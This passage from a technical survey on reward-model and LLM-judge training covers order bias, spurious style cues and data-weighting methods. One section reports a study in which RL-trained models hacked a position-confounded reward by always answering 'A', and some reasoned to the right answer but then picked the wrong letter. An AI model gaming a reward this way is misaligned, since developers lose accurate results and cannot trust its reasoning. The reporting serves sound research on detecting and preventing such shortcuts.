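An order swap presents the same pair with the first and second response exchanged. The flip rate $f$ is the share of pairs on which the model picks a different response after the swap. Consistent accuracy $c$ is the share on which it picks the better response in both orders. Since a flipped pair counts as half right, average accuracy over the two orders is $c + f/2$. Three judges that differ greatly can therefore have the same average on 100 pairs:

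| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 40% |
| Z | 20 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 20% |

Judge X gives the same verdict in both orders on every pair, while judge Z does so on only 20 pairs. But a high flip rate does not prove that a judge prefers one slot. A judge that chooses at random flips on about half of all pairs without preferring either slot, so a tester should also count how many flips favour the first slot and how many favour the second.

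Comparing a judge's total accuracy in the two orders is a weaker test than counting the pairs it gets right in only one order. Suppose a judge always answers "A". If the better response is always in slot A, the judge scores 100%, then 0% after a swap. If the better responses are split evenly between the slots, it scores 50% both times, and the comparison misses the bias. The gap between the two accuracies is only a lower bound on the share of pairs that the judge gets right in just one order.

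In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this weaker test on several judges. One was their own Rubric-ARM, which writes a rubric for the prompt and then compares the responses against it. They ran the test with every pair in its original order, with every pair swapped, and with pairs swapped at random. The table gives accuracy on PPE-IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, and the average over six tests of the gap between the best and worst of the three settings.

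| Judge | One fixed order | The other fixed order | Random order | Average gap, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 1.3 |

RRM-7B is a reward reasoning model, a judge that writes out its reasoning before choosing. It is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' robust reward model, the RRM of the previous section. Its accuracy changes by 46.2 points depending on the order of the two responses, so it must be right in only one order on at least 46% of the pairs. In random order it scores 51.0%, which looks like guessing, so its strong preference for one slot can't be detected from that score.

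Xu, Liu and colleagues credit Rubric-ARM's stability to shuffling the responses during training, but they did not train a version without shuffling. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that learned from worked examples instead of reinforcement learning, was already fairly stable. Flips in opposite directions cancel in these totals, so more than 1.3% of verdicts may flip even though the gap is only 1.3 points.

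### Random order and both orders

The simplest control is to randomly assign the preferred response in each training pair to slot A or slot B with equal probability. On average, the slot then carries no information about the label, but small groups of pairs can still be unbalanced by chance. In a topic with 20 pairs, one of the slots will hold at least 14 of the preferred responses about 12% of the time, and a model that recognises the topic could use that imbalance to predict the label. Drawing a new random order on each pass over the data reduces the problem.

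Including every pair in both orders balances position exactly within every topic, every length difference and every other grouping of the pairs, because each pair adds one win to each slot. A model that uses only the slot cannot get its average loss below ln 2, as with a polarity flip. Each pass then takes twice as much computation, or covers half as many different pairs with the same amount.

Neither control guarantees that a model will prefer the same response in both orders of a new pair. With the Bradley–Terry loss, a slot preference raises the loss on training pairs shown in both orders, but a large network can learn the right answers to those pairs and still choose by slot on hard pairs it has not seen. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one discourages slot preference even less. On a pair that the judge cannot decide, always answering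 "A" receives 1 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5. Guessing which response is better and keeping that guess in both orders also receives 0.5 on average, so the reward does not favor consistency over choosing by slot.

### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues changed the reward in J1 to deal with this. They process both orders of a pair in the same batch and pay 1 only if the judge picks the better response both times. The average rewards for an undecidable pair then differ:

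| What the judge does | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward only if both are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin in each order | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Guesses one response and keeps to it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The consistency reward favours picking the same response in both orders, for whatever reason. A judge can earn it by always picking the longer response, because a response's length stays the same when the order changes. A consistency reward should therefore be combined with balancing for cues within the text, or it may replace a preference for one position with a preference for length.

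Whitehouse and colleagues compared these controls by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 22,000 synthetic preference pairs. They also used the same pairs to train a pointwise judge, which gives each response a score from 0 to 10 and earned a reward of 1 whenever it scored the better response higher. They tested all the judges on PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, and on JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs. For the pointwise judge, the table's flip columns show ties instead, and the average counts a tie as half right.

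| Judge | PPE: average accuracy | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips or ties | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Pairwise, one random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Pairwise, both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Pairwise, consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
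| Pointwise | 58.5% | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

Showing both orders made no difference to flips on PPE Correctness, and on JudgeBench the improvement over a single random order was about 18 pairs. The consistency reward did more, reducing flips on PPE Correctness by about 8 percentage points. Of those 8 points, about 5 were pairs that the judge now got right in both orders, and 3 were pairs that it now got wrong in both. Average accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if the judge had mostly learned to keep the same guess when the order changed.

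Comparing total accuracy between the two orders is a weak test for order effects. The untrained model scored 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other, although 44% of its verdicts flipped when the responses were swapped.

### Scoring each response alone

The pointwise judge, whose verdict cannot flip when the responses are swapped, has by far the best consistent accuracy in the table, and Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the pairwise judge on this measure. But consistent accuracy gives no credit for a flipped pair. If a flip or a tie counts as half right, the pointwise judge scores 58.5% on PPE Correctness, no better than the 58.8% of the pairwise judge trained on both orders. The pointwise judge replaced most of the pairwise judge's unstable verdicts with stable ones, many of them wrong.

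The advantage was smaller for models with 70 billion parameters. On PPE Correctness, the pointwise judge was right on 65.0% of pairs, and the pairwise judge trained on both orders was right in both orders on 61.2%. On JudgeBench, both scored 60.0%.

The main drawback of separate scoring is ties. An ordinary reward model outputs a decimal number and almost never gives two responses the same score, but a language model that writes its score as text often does. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked untrained judges to score responses from 1 to 9. When they took each judge's most likely score, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 35%.

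Many of these ties hide a preference. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, and the other a 60% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. By comparing these averages, Wang and colleagues picked the better response in 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's. Overall accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

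This averaging helps less when the judge reasons in writing first, because the reasoning usually leaves only one likely score. With written reasoning, Llama gained only about 3 points from averaging. J1's judges reason first, and Whitehouse and colleagues instead averaged the scores from several separate runs, which also reduced ties.

### Averaging the two orders

A pairwise judge can also give a stable verdict if it reads the pair in both orders and the developer combines the results. Combining the verdicts can give a different result from combining the probabilities behind them. For example, a judge might give response X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and a 40% chance when X comes second. The two verdicts disagree, so combining them gives a tie, but the probabilities average 65%, so X wins. Wang and colleagues tried both methods with Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench and also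 let the judge call a tie. Combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy, and combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%.

*BayesJudge* includes a simple model of why this works. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, suppose that the judge's log-odds for response X over response Y depend on a quality difference $\theta$ and a slot preference $\beta$, which changes sign when the order changes:

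$$\ell_{XY} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{YX} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

The subscripts give the order of presentation. Adding the two equations removes $\beta$, and subtracting them removes $\theta$. In the example, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, so $\theta$ is 0.45 and $\beta$ is 0.65. Without the slot preference, X would have a 71% chance of winning. A single order isn't enough to distinguish a better response from a preferred slot, because only the sum of $\theta$ and $\beta$ affects the result.

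Checking both orders means the judge must read every pair twice whenever it is used. Rubric-ARM does this when it uses its judge to train a language model. For DPO, it keeps only the pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. For reinforcement learning, it averages the two verdicts, so a response earns a reward of one half when the verdict flips with the order. Keeping only consistent pairs does not guarantee good labels. The eight-billion-parameter J1 judge trained on both orders was right on about 62% of the PPE Correctness pairs where its verdicts agreed, only slightly above its overall average of 59%.

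### How biased are recent judges?

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported how three small commercial and open models judged pairs of news summaries when the order was swapped. The pairs came from SummEval, a dataset of summaries with human ratings, and the study appears to have used 1,000 pairs for each model.

| Judge | Pairs affected by order | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other changes |
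|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first summary in both orders on one. Its estimated $\beta$ was about −2.35, compared with −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The true preference may be even stronger, because the method estimated only 1.40 in a simulation where the true $\beta$ was 2.0. None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so larger judges may do better.

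Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining verdicts from different judges cancels their biases. These three judges all tend to prefer the response shown second, so combining their verdicts from a single order of the responses would not remove that bias.

Scoring each response on its own removes the effect of response order, but the order of other items in the prompt can still affect the score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges that score one text against a rubric. For rubrics that describe each score from 1 to 5, they rotated the descriptions so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

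When a judge scored coherence, fluency and other qualities in one prompt, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

If both responses in a pair are scored with the same rubric, with its score descriptions in the same order, a shift that affects them equally cancels out, but the shifts were not always equal. With four candidate answers per prompt, averaging scores over different orders changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, compared with using a fixed order. Ties may account for some of these changes, since a fixed order tends to produce whole-number scores and averaging produces finer ones.

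Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten orders gave, and averaging over five gave about 85%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked reference points to the prompt reduced the bias by about a third.

### When the right answer is always in the same place

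If developers forget to randomise the order, a model can learn a position rule that later training does not fully remove. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested an extreme case in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned GSM8K maths problems into four-option questions and trained ten small and medium-sized models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning. In one version of the training data the correct option was always A, and in the other its position varied. Every reward was correct in both versions, as with Jia and Wu's tag, but in the first version a model could earn the same reward by always answering "A" as by solving the problems.

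When tested on 135 new questions with shuffled options, many of the models trained on the first version no longer chose answers by their content. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "A" 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. Llama-3.1-8B answered "A" 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% after training on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models (7B and 14B) mostly kept solving the problems. Ability alone does not explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-8B could also solve most of the problems.

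Some models still worked out the right answer before choosing the wrong letter. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another (option D) but answered "A". A language model that checked the written reasoning found such a mismatch in 66% of this model's answers, compared with 6% after shuffled training. A stricter check, based only on the final number in the reasoning, found it in 19%. The low accuracy here therefore partly reflects how the model chose its letter rather than its ability to do the arithmetic.

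The rule also spread to questions unlike those in training. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose "A" 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues then asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning money through honest work. It chose the violent option in 84% of 50 samples when that option was in slot A and never when it was in slot B, so the model was following the slot and had not come to prefer violence. Most of the larger models chose the honest option almost every time. Both tests are small, and the second used only one prompt, but the changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B are too large to be due to chance.

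Mishra and colleagues next gave the affected models 200 more training steps with shuffled options. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-3B's mismatch rate fell from 66% to about 1%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell only from 43% to 25%, more than twice the 11% it had after shuffled training alone. The rule persisted more outside mathematics. Two of the three retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose "A" on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and the model still chose the violent option in slot A 70% of the time.

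Real preference data would rarely put every preferred response in the same position, and longer retraining might have removed more of the rule. But randomising the order before training takes no real effort, while repairing a model afterwards took extra training that did not always work. A developer who has to repair a model should include varied subjects in the shuffled data, because recovery in mathematics did not reliably carry over to other questions.

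### Order effects in human labels

Survey researchers have long known that the order of options can change people's answers too, which is why many questionnaires randomise it. The size of the effect in preference labelling probably depends on how long the responses are, how close they are in quality and how the screen presents them.

Swapping the order of the responses after people have labelled the pairs does not correct this bias. Suppose annotators choose the left-hand response in 60% of pairs where the two are equally good. If the screen always shows a new model's response on the left and an old model's on the right, the new model wins 60% of those pairs. Including every pair in both orders balances the positions in the training data, but each label stays with its response, so the new model still wins 60%. A reward model trained on this data may learn to favour the new model's style.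 An order-swap test will not detect this, because swapping the responses does not change their style.

If the sides are randomised during labelling, annotators' preference for the left helps each model equally often and only adds noise to the labels. The preference also becomes easy to measure. With 10,000 randomised pairs, the left-hand response should win 50% of the time, give or take about one percentage point, so 52% would be clear evidence of bias.

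To correct individual labels, a developer can show each close pair to different people in opposite orders and record a tie when they disagree. This doubles the cost of labelling those pairs. People can also rate each response separately, as SummEval's annotators did. Zhang and colleagues derived human preferences from those ratings, so the order of the two responses in a pair could not affect the preferences, although a rating may still depend on which responses the person read earlier.

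## Choosing and weighting the pairs

A developer who has ordinary pairs, contrast pairs, flips and ties must still choose which of them to train on and how much weight to give each. Language models can easily generate candidate pairs, but training on them takes time, and the model learns nothing new from many of them.

### Dropping what a weak model gets right

An early approach was to throw out whatever a weak model could solve. WinoGrande, a dataset from 2019, asks which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence. Its creators filtered it with an algorithm called AFLite:

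1. Turn each problem into a list of numbers with a pretrained language model.
2. Train 64 linear classifiers on random parts of the data, and have each one answer problems that it did not train on.
3. Remove up to 500 of the problems that at least 75% of the classifiers got right.
4. Repeat until few such problems remain.

Removing the problems that a linear classifier could solve reduced the set from about 44,000 to about 12,000, and nobody had to specify which cues to look for. A linear classifier can't reason much, so a problem it solves probably has a giveaway in the wording. The filters in Crome and RRM use an ordinary reward model in much the same way.

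But a weak model can also be right for good reasons. Keeping only the pairs where it disagrees with the label removes many in which a plainly correct answer beats a plainly wrong one, and a dataset needs some of these. The remaining pairs are also more likely to be mislabelled. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled, and that the weak model picks the truly better response 80% of the time. It then disagrees with the label on 190 of the correctly labelled pairs and 40 of the mislabelled ones. Keeping only those 230 pairs raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 17%.

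Filtering also fits the data to one model's weaknesses. Cues that the weak model doesn't use stay in the data, and cues that it uses can end up reversed. If the model always picks the longer response, and the longer response wins 80 of 100 pairs, dropping every pair it gets right leaves only the 20 pairs that the shorter response wins. AFLite reduces this risk by removing a few problems at a time and training new classifiers each round, so filtering slows down once a cue stops predicting the answer. Crome and RRM filter in a single pass.

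Weighting can balance the data without dropping any pairs. In the same 100 pairs, giving each of the 20 exceptions a weight of 4 makes them count as much as the other 80, so length no longer predicts the label. This only works if there are exceptions. No set of positive weights would have helped Jia and Wu's models when the tag marked the right option in every example. Extra weight also does little once a large network has memorised the exceptions, because they then contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

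### Choosing ties by their margin

A tie has no effect on training if the model already gives both responses the same score, so some ties are much more useful than others. In October 2026, Moya and colleagues published Selective Tie Learning, a method for picking the most useful ties from a pool.

They measure reliance on spurious features by the average square of what those features contribute to the margin. They then work out how this measure would change if one tie joined the training data with a small weight and the model trained to convergence again. The predicted reduction is the tie's influence, which is proportional to

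$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) a$$

where $m$ is the margin on the tie. The first factor is the strength of the tie's pull, as in the gradient given earlier. The factor $a$ measures how far that pull works against the cues the model currently uses, once the model has readjusted its other weights. A negative product means that the tie would increase the reliance, which can happen when weakening one cue strengthens another. In a linear model with 500 candidate ties, the predictions differed from the results of actual retraining by about 4% overall, and they had the right sign for 99.8% of the ties.

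Calculating $a$ requires knowledge of the spurious features and of the curvature of the loss, which is expensive to estimate for a language model. The margin only requires running the trained model and its reference copy on both responses. Moya and colleagues prove that the margin alone gives the expected influence, up to a constant, if the differences within the ties follow a normal distribution with the same correlations as the spurious differences in ordinary pairs:

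$$\text{expected influence} \;\propto\; m\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

A tie is worth more when the margin is larger, whichever response the model prefers. A tie with a margin of 2 is worth about 3.3 times as much as one with a margin of 1, and a tie with a margin of 4 about 8.3 times as much. A tie with a large margin has a stronger effect on training, and its two responses probably differ in the cues the model relies on most. If a reward model scores a flattering answer 3 points above an equally good plain one, that tie exposes a shortcut. If it scores a bulleted answer 0.1 points above the same text in prose, there is little to correct.

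The procedure trains a model on the ordinary pairs, ranks the ties by absolute margin, and then trains a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the highest-ranked ties. Moya and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a new version of the hotel comparison, in which each tie pairs a hotel with a copy that has seven irrelevant details from another hotel. In the other task, a safe response always beats an unsafe one and usually contains more blue-diamond emojis, and each tie pairs a safe response with the same text without emojis.

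| Ties added | Hotels, details uninformative | Hotels, details reversed | Emojis uninformative | Emojis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 74.6% | 77.5% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.9% | 92.1% | 81.3% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 95.3% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

Without ties, the model scored 30.5% on the reversed hotels. A model that had learned to prefer worse-looking hotels would also do well on the reversed test, but not when the details are uninformative, so the gains in both columns suggest that the model did not learn this preference. On the hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The full pool did not lower accuracy on ordinary hotel pairs, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary emoji pairs from 96.1% to 92.6%.

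A designer who knows the cues could probably get some of this benefit by writing ties that differ more in them.

The starting point of training also matters. When Moya and colleagues added all 2,000 ties but continued from the model that had already learned the shortcut, accuracy on the reversed hotels reached only 80.2%. The average squared margin on new ties was 32.8, compared with 27.4 before any tie training and 0.5 for a model trained from the original starting point. With just 100 ties, however, continuing gave higher accuracy (67.3% against 55.9%).

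The evidence comes from small models and planted cues. The researchers repeated the test only once on the larger Qwen3-4B, where 500 selected ties gave 62.6% on the reversed hotels, against 27.2% for 500 random ones. The method also assumes that a pool of ties already exists, and in these experiments building it required knowing the cue. The theory does not cover RRM's ties, because two responses borrowed from other prompts differ in more than spurious features.

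When ties rest on someone's judgement, a large margin can also mean that the responses are not really equal and the model has detected the difference. If 50 of 1,000 candidate ties are false and all 50 have large margins, half of the 100 ties with the largest margins could be false. A developer should therefore have someone recheck the selected ties, which takes less work than rechecking the whole pool.

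### Lowering the weight of style-sensitive pairs

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than RRM, needs no ties. It keeps every ordinary pair but reduces the weight of those whose margin depends on style. Before training, fixed rules make several altered copies of each winning response. They strip out formatting, cut repetition, tone down confident or flattering phrases, and shorten the response if it is much longer than the losing one. Stricter rules for mathematics and code preserve every number.

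During training, the current reward model compares each copy with the original loser. If $m$ is the original margin and $m_k$ is the margin with copy $k$ out of $K$, the pair's sensitivity $s$ and weight $w$ are

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |m - m_k| + \mu f, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $f$ is the share of copies that score below the loser and $\mu$ sets the penalty for this. Suppose the original margin is 1.5 and two copies have margins of 1.1 and 0.9. The average change is 0.5 and neither copy loses, so the pair counts half as much as usual at that step. The first 5% of training uses ordinary weights, because the margins mean little at that stage.

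Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench. In RM-Bench, the correct response has the richer style in easy pairs, the wrong response has it in hard pairs, and the styles match in normal pairs. RewardBench 2 is a newer general test.

| Model and training | RM-Bench easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
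| 4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| 8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 86.9% | 67.9% |
| 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 87.5% | 68.0% |

The improvement on normal pairs suggests that the smaller model also became better at judging content. But it still did 41 points worse on hard pairs than on easy ones, so it kept much of its reliance on style.

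The weights need to be updated as the model changes during training. When Liu and colleagues computed the sensitivities once, before training, the 4B model scored 38.5% on hard pairs, worse than with ordinary training. Computing them once after the opening phase gave 40.2%, and recomputing them throughout gave the 50.0% in the table. Recomputing them throughout adds about 12% to the cost of training.

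### Pairs that are both informative and full of cues

Many of the most useful pairs also contain cues. A long answer may win because its extra paragraph explains the point. Cutting that paragraph should lower the score, but DynaCF reduces the pair's weight when it does. For general text, a copy passes the check if its token overlap with the original is at least 0.55, so it can lose much of the content. The weight also depends on the size of the rewards. A pair whose margin falls from 4 to 3 gets the minimum weight, although the winner's predicted probability only falls from 98% to 95%.

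The weighting is also lopsided, because only winning responses have copies and the length rule applies only to long winners. In the earlier dataset, the longer response wins 60 pairs on content, and the longer and shorter responses each win 20 of the pairs with equal content. If every pair won by the longer response drops to a weight of 0.1, the pairs with equal content have a total weight of 2 for the longer response and 20 for the shorter one, which would teach the model to prefer shorter responses. Recomputing the weights should prevent this extreme, since the weights rise again as length loses its effect on the scores. The steady accuracy on easy pairs also suggests that DynaCF did not overcorrect much.

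A second weighting method gives a clearer picture of what can go wrong.

### Patterning: from a target to a set of weights

Patterning starts with a change that the developer wants to see in the model and works back to the weights that should produce it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used it on a Gemma 2 9B reward model and 74,508 pairs from Skywork:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs with equal weights.
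2. Make many slightly different versions of this model by adding noise to its parameters while keeping its training loss low.
3. Record each version's loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench.
4. Use these records to estimate how extra weight on each pair would change each RM-Bench loss.
5. Choose a target for the three losses, solve for the smallest change in the weights that should reach it, and train a new model with those weights.

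The estimate in the fourth step is the pair's susceptibility,

$$\chi_j = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on one part of RM-Bench, $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. Suppose the versions that do unusually well on a certain pair also tend to do well on hard questions. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, so extra weight on that pair should lower the hard loss. The new weights are

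$$\rho = 1 + \alpha\,\chi^{+} d\mu$$

with $d\mu$ for the target, $\chi^{+}$ for the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities (which gives the smallest solution), and $\alpha$ for the strength of the change. The main target was (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on easy pairs and a lower loss on normal and hard ones. Asking for worse results on easy pairs makes sense because the model owes some of its success there to style.

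Some weights come out negative. Wang and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in those pairs, about 5% of the data, so nearly 4,000 of the new model's training labels were reversed. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Weights | RM-Bench easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
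| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs fell from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on normal pairs did not improve, so the model relied less on style without becoming a better judge of content. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat but hardly changed in code.

The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A full answer should beat a refusal on these, but accuracy on easy pairs of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal. These pairs contain a length cue, but they also teach the model not to refuse needlessly. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them. When the researchers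 set these weights back to 1, accuracy fell by 13 points instead of 44, and the gain on hard pairs was as large as before. A developer using any weighting method should therefore check which kinds of pairs lost the most weight.

Splitting the target by subject into fifteen targets also prevented most of this damage, but it reversed 18% of the labels and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by more.

Length alone does not account for the weights. Wang and colleagues tested weights based only on word counts, with a similar overall spread. In a single run, accuracy rose to 72.0% on hard pairs but fell to 46.3% on easy ones, and the RewardBench 2 score dropped by 9.4 points. They tested only one weighting strength, so weaker weighting might have done better.

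Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, which is a lot of computation for removing a style bias. However, the weights can be reused without new estimates. When reused, they improved hard-pair accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B. The RM-Bench gains may overstate the method's benefit, since the targets came from the same benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings.

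### Changing the loss or the model instead

Other methods leave the pairs and their weights alone. PRISM, from Ye and colleagues, changes the loss. It measures a list of cues in each response, including length, variety of vocabulary and GPT-4o's rating of sycophancy, and then minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma(m - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 R$$

Here $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar cues and close to 0 when their cues differ a lot. Pairs with similar cues therefore need a larger margin, which has much the same effect as giving them more weight. The effect is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. When the two responses have equal scores, the larger margin raises the pair's gradient weight from 0.5 to at most 0.525. The term $R$, which sums the squared correlations between the scores and each cue within a batch, probably has a larger effect. The measured features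 also include GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness, which is odd because a reward model ought to follow helpfulness.

Ye and colleagues report near-zero correlations between PRISM's scores and length, tone and sycophancy on RM-Bench, but PRISM scored 90.6% on easy pairs and only 46.9% on hard ones. A low correlation across all responses evidently does not rule out a strong preference for style between two answers to the same prompt. PRISM's overall RM-Bench score of 71.0% was the highest in the comparison, just above a Skywork model's 70.1%. The models were trained on different data, so the loss may not explain the difference.

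*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. A second predictor learns to predict the preference from the other part, and training removes whatever information helps it do so. The method needs no list of cues, and the paper reports better accuracy on mathematics and dialogue and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. However, it is not obvious why the split should keep length out of the part used for the reward. If length predicts the labels, the loss favors keeping it in that part, and training against the second predictor removes it from the other. A penalty on the amount of information in the part used for the reward may help, but it does not distinguish length from quality.

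*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by editing only a finished reward model's last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. The method learns a direction in that representation for each cue on a list, then reduces the layer's dependence on those directions as much as possible without exceeding a limit on lost accuracy. For a new dataset, it picks the cues that affect the scores most, without using the labels.

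Of the studies in this section, only this one directly compares a model edit (BiasReducer) with a data method (further training on RRM-style data). It tested both on five reward models, and the table gives the average gain in percentage points over the original models. Arena-StyleConflict is a set of human preferences in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, and JudgeBiasBench tests for a range of biases.

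| Method | RM-Bench hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on RRM-style data | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| BiasReducer, one cue | 6.2 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| BiasReducer, several cues | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |

BiasReducer clearly outperforms RRM, but the comparison may understate what RRM can do because the RRM models started from finished reward models that were already biased. In Moya and colleagues' experiments, when there were many ties, continued training removed less of a shortcut than training a new model did. A model can also score well on hard pairs by overcorrecting. Wang and colleagues' word-count weights reached 72.0% on them, well above BiasReducer's average of 60.8%, but produced a worse reward model.

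The closest comparison for Patterning is SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a reward model while it runs. Patterning gained 14.2 points on hard pairs. SteerRM's best gain was 10.3 points in its main setting, or 13.2 when RM-Bench samples helped to identify the features. These figures come from different reward models. The papers on Selective Tie Learning, DynaCF and Patterning do not compare their methods with one another, and the methods cannot be ranked because the papers use different tasks and models.

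Compute and purpose are better grounds for choosing a method. Editing the last layer takes little compute and suits a reward model that is already in use, but it leaves the data unchanged, so the next model trained on them can learn the same shortcut. It also doesn't carry over directly to DPO, which has no separate reward layer to edit. Selected ties and new weights both work with DPO, but they require another training run.

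## Testing whether the shortcut is gone

An ordinary held-out test can't show whether a reward model still relies on length, because the longer response is preferred as often in the test pairs as it was in training. Removing the shortcut can even lower the test score slightly, as happened with Crome on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

A test set from another source helps only if it lacks the cue. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports an accidental cue in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The correct solution always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

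### Four ways to break the correlation

A developer can check a dataset for shortcuts in the responses by training a separate model on the responses alone, much as Poliak and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone. A high score shows only that a shortcut is available, as the title of *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) suggests, and a score near chance doesn't prove that the data are clean. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1% on SNLI, and adding one word from the premise raised this to 74.6%. A hypothesis-only model could not find the extra cue because it lay in the combination of that word with the hypothesis. A test without prompts could miss flattery in the same way.

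The developer can also test a finished reward model with the prompt blanked out. The model passes if it scores near 50%. A higher score is a failure only if it exceeds the score of people who see just the two responses.

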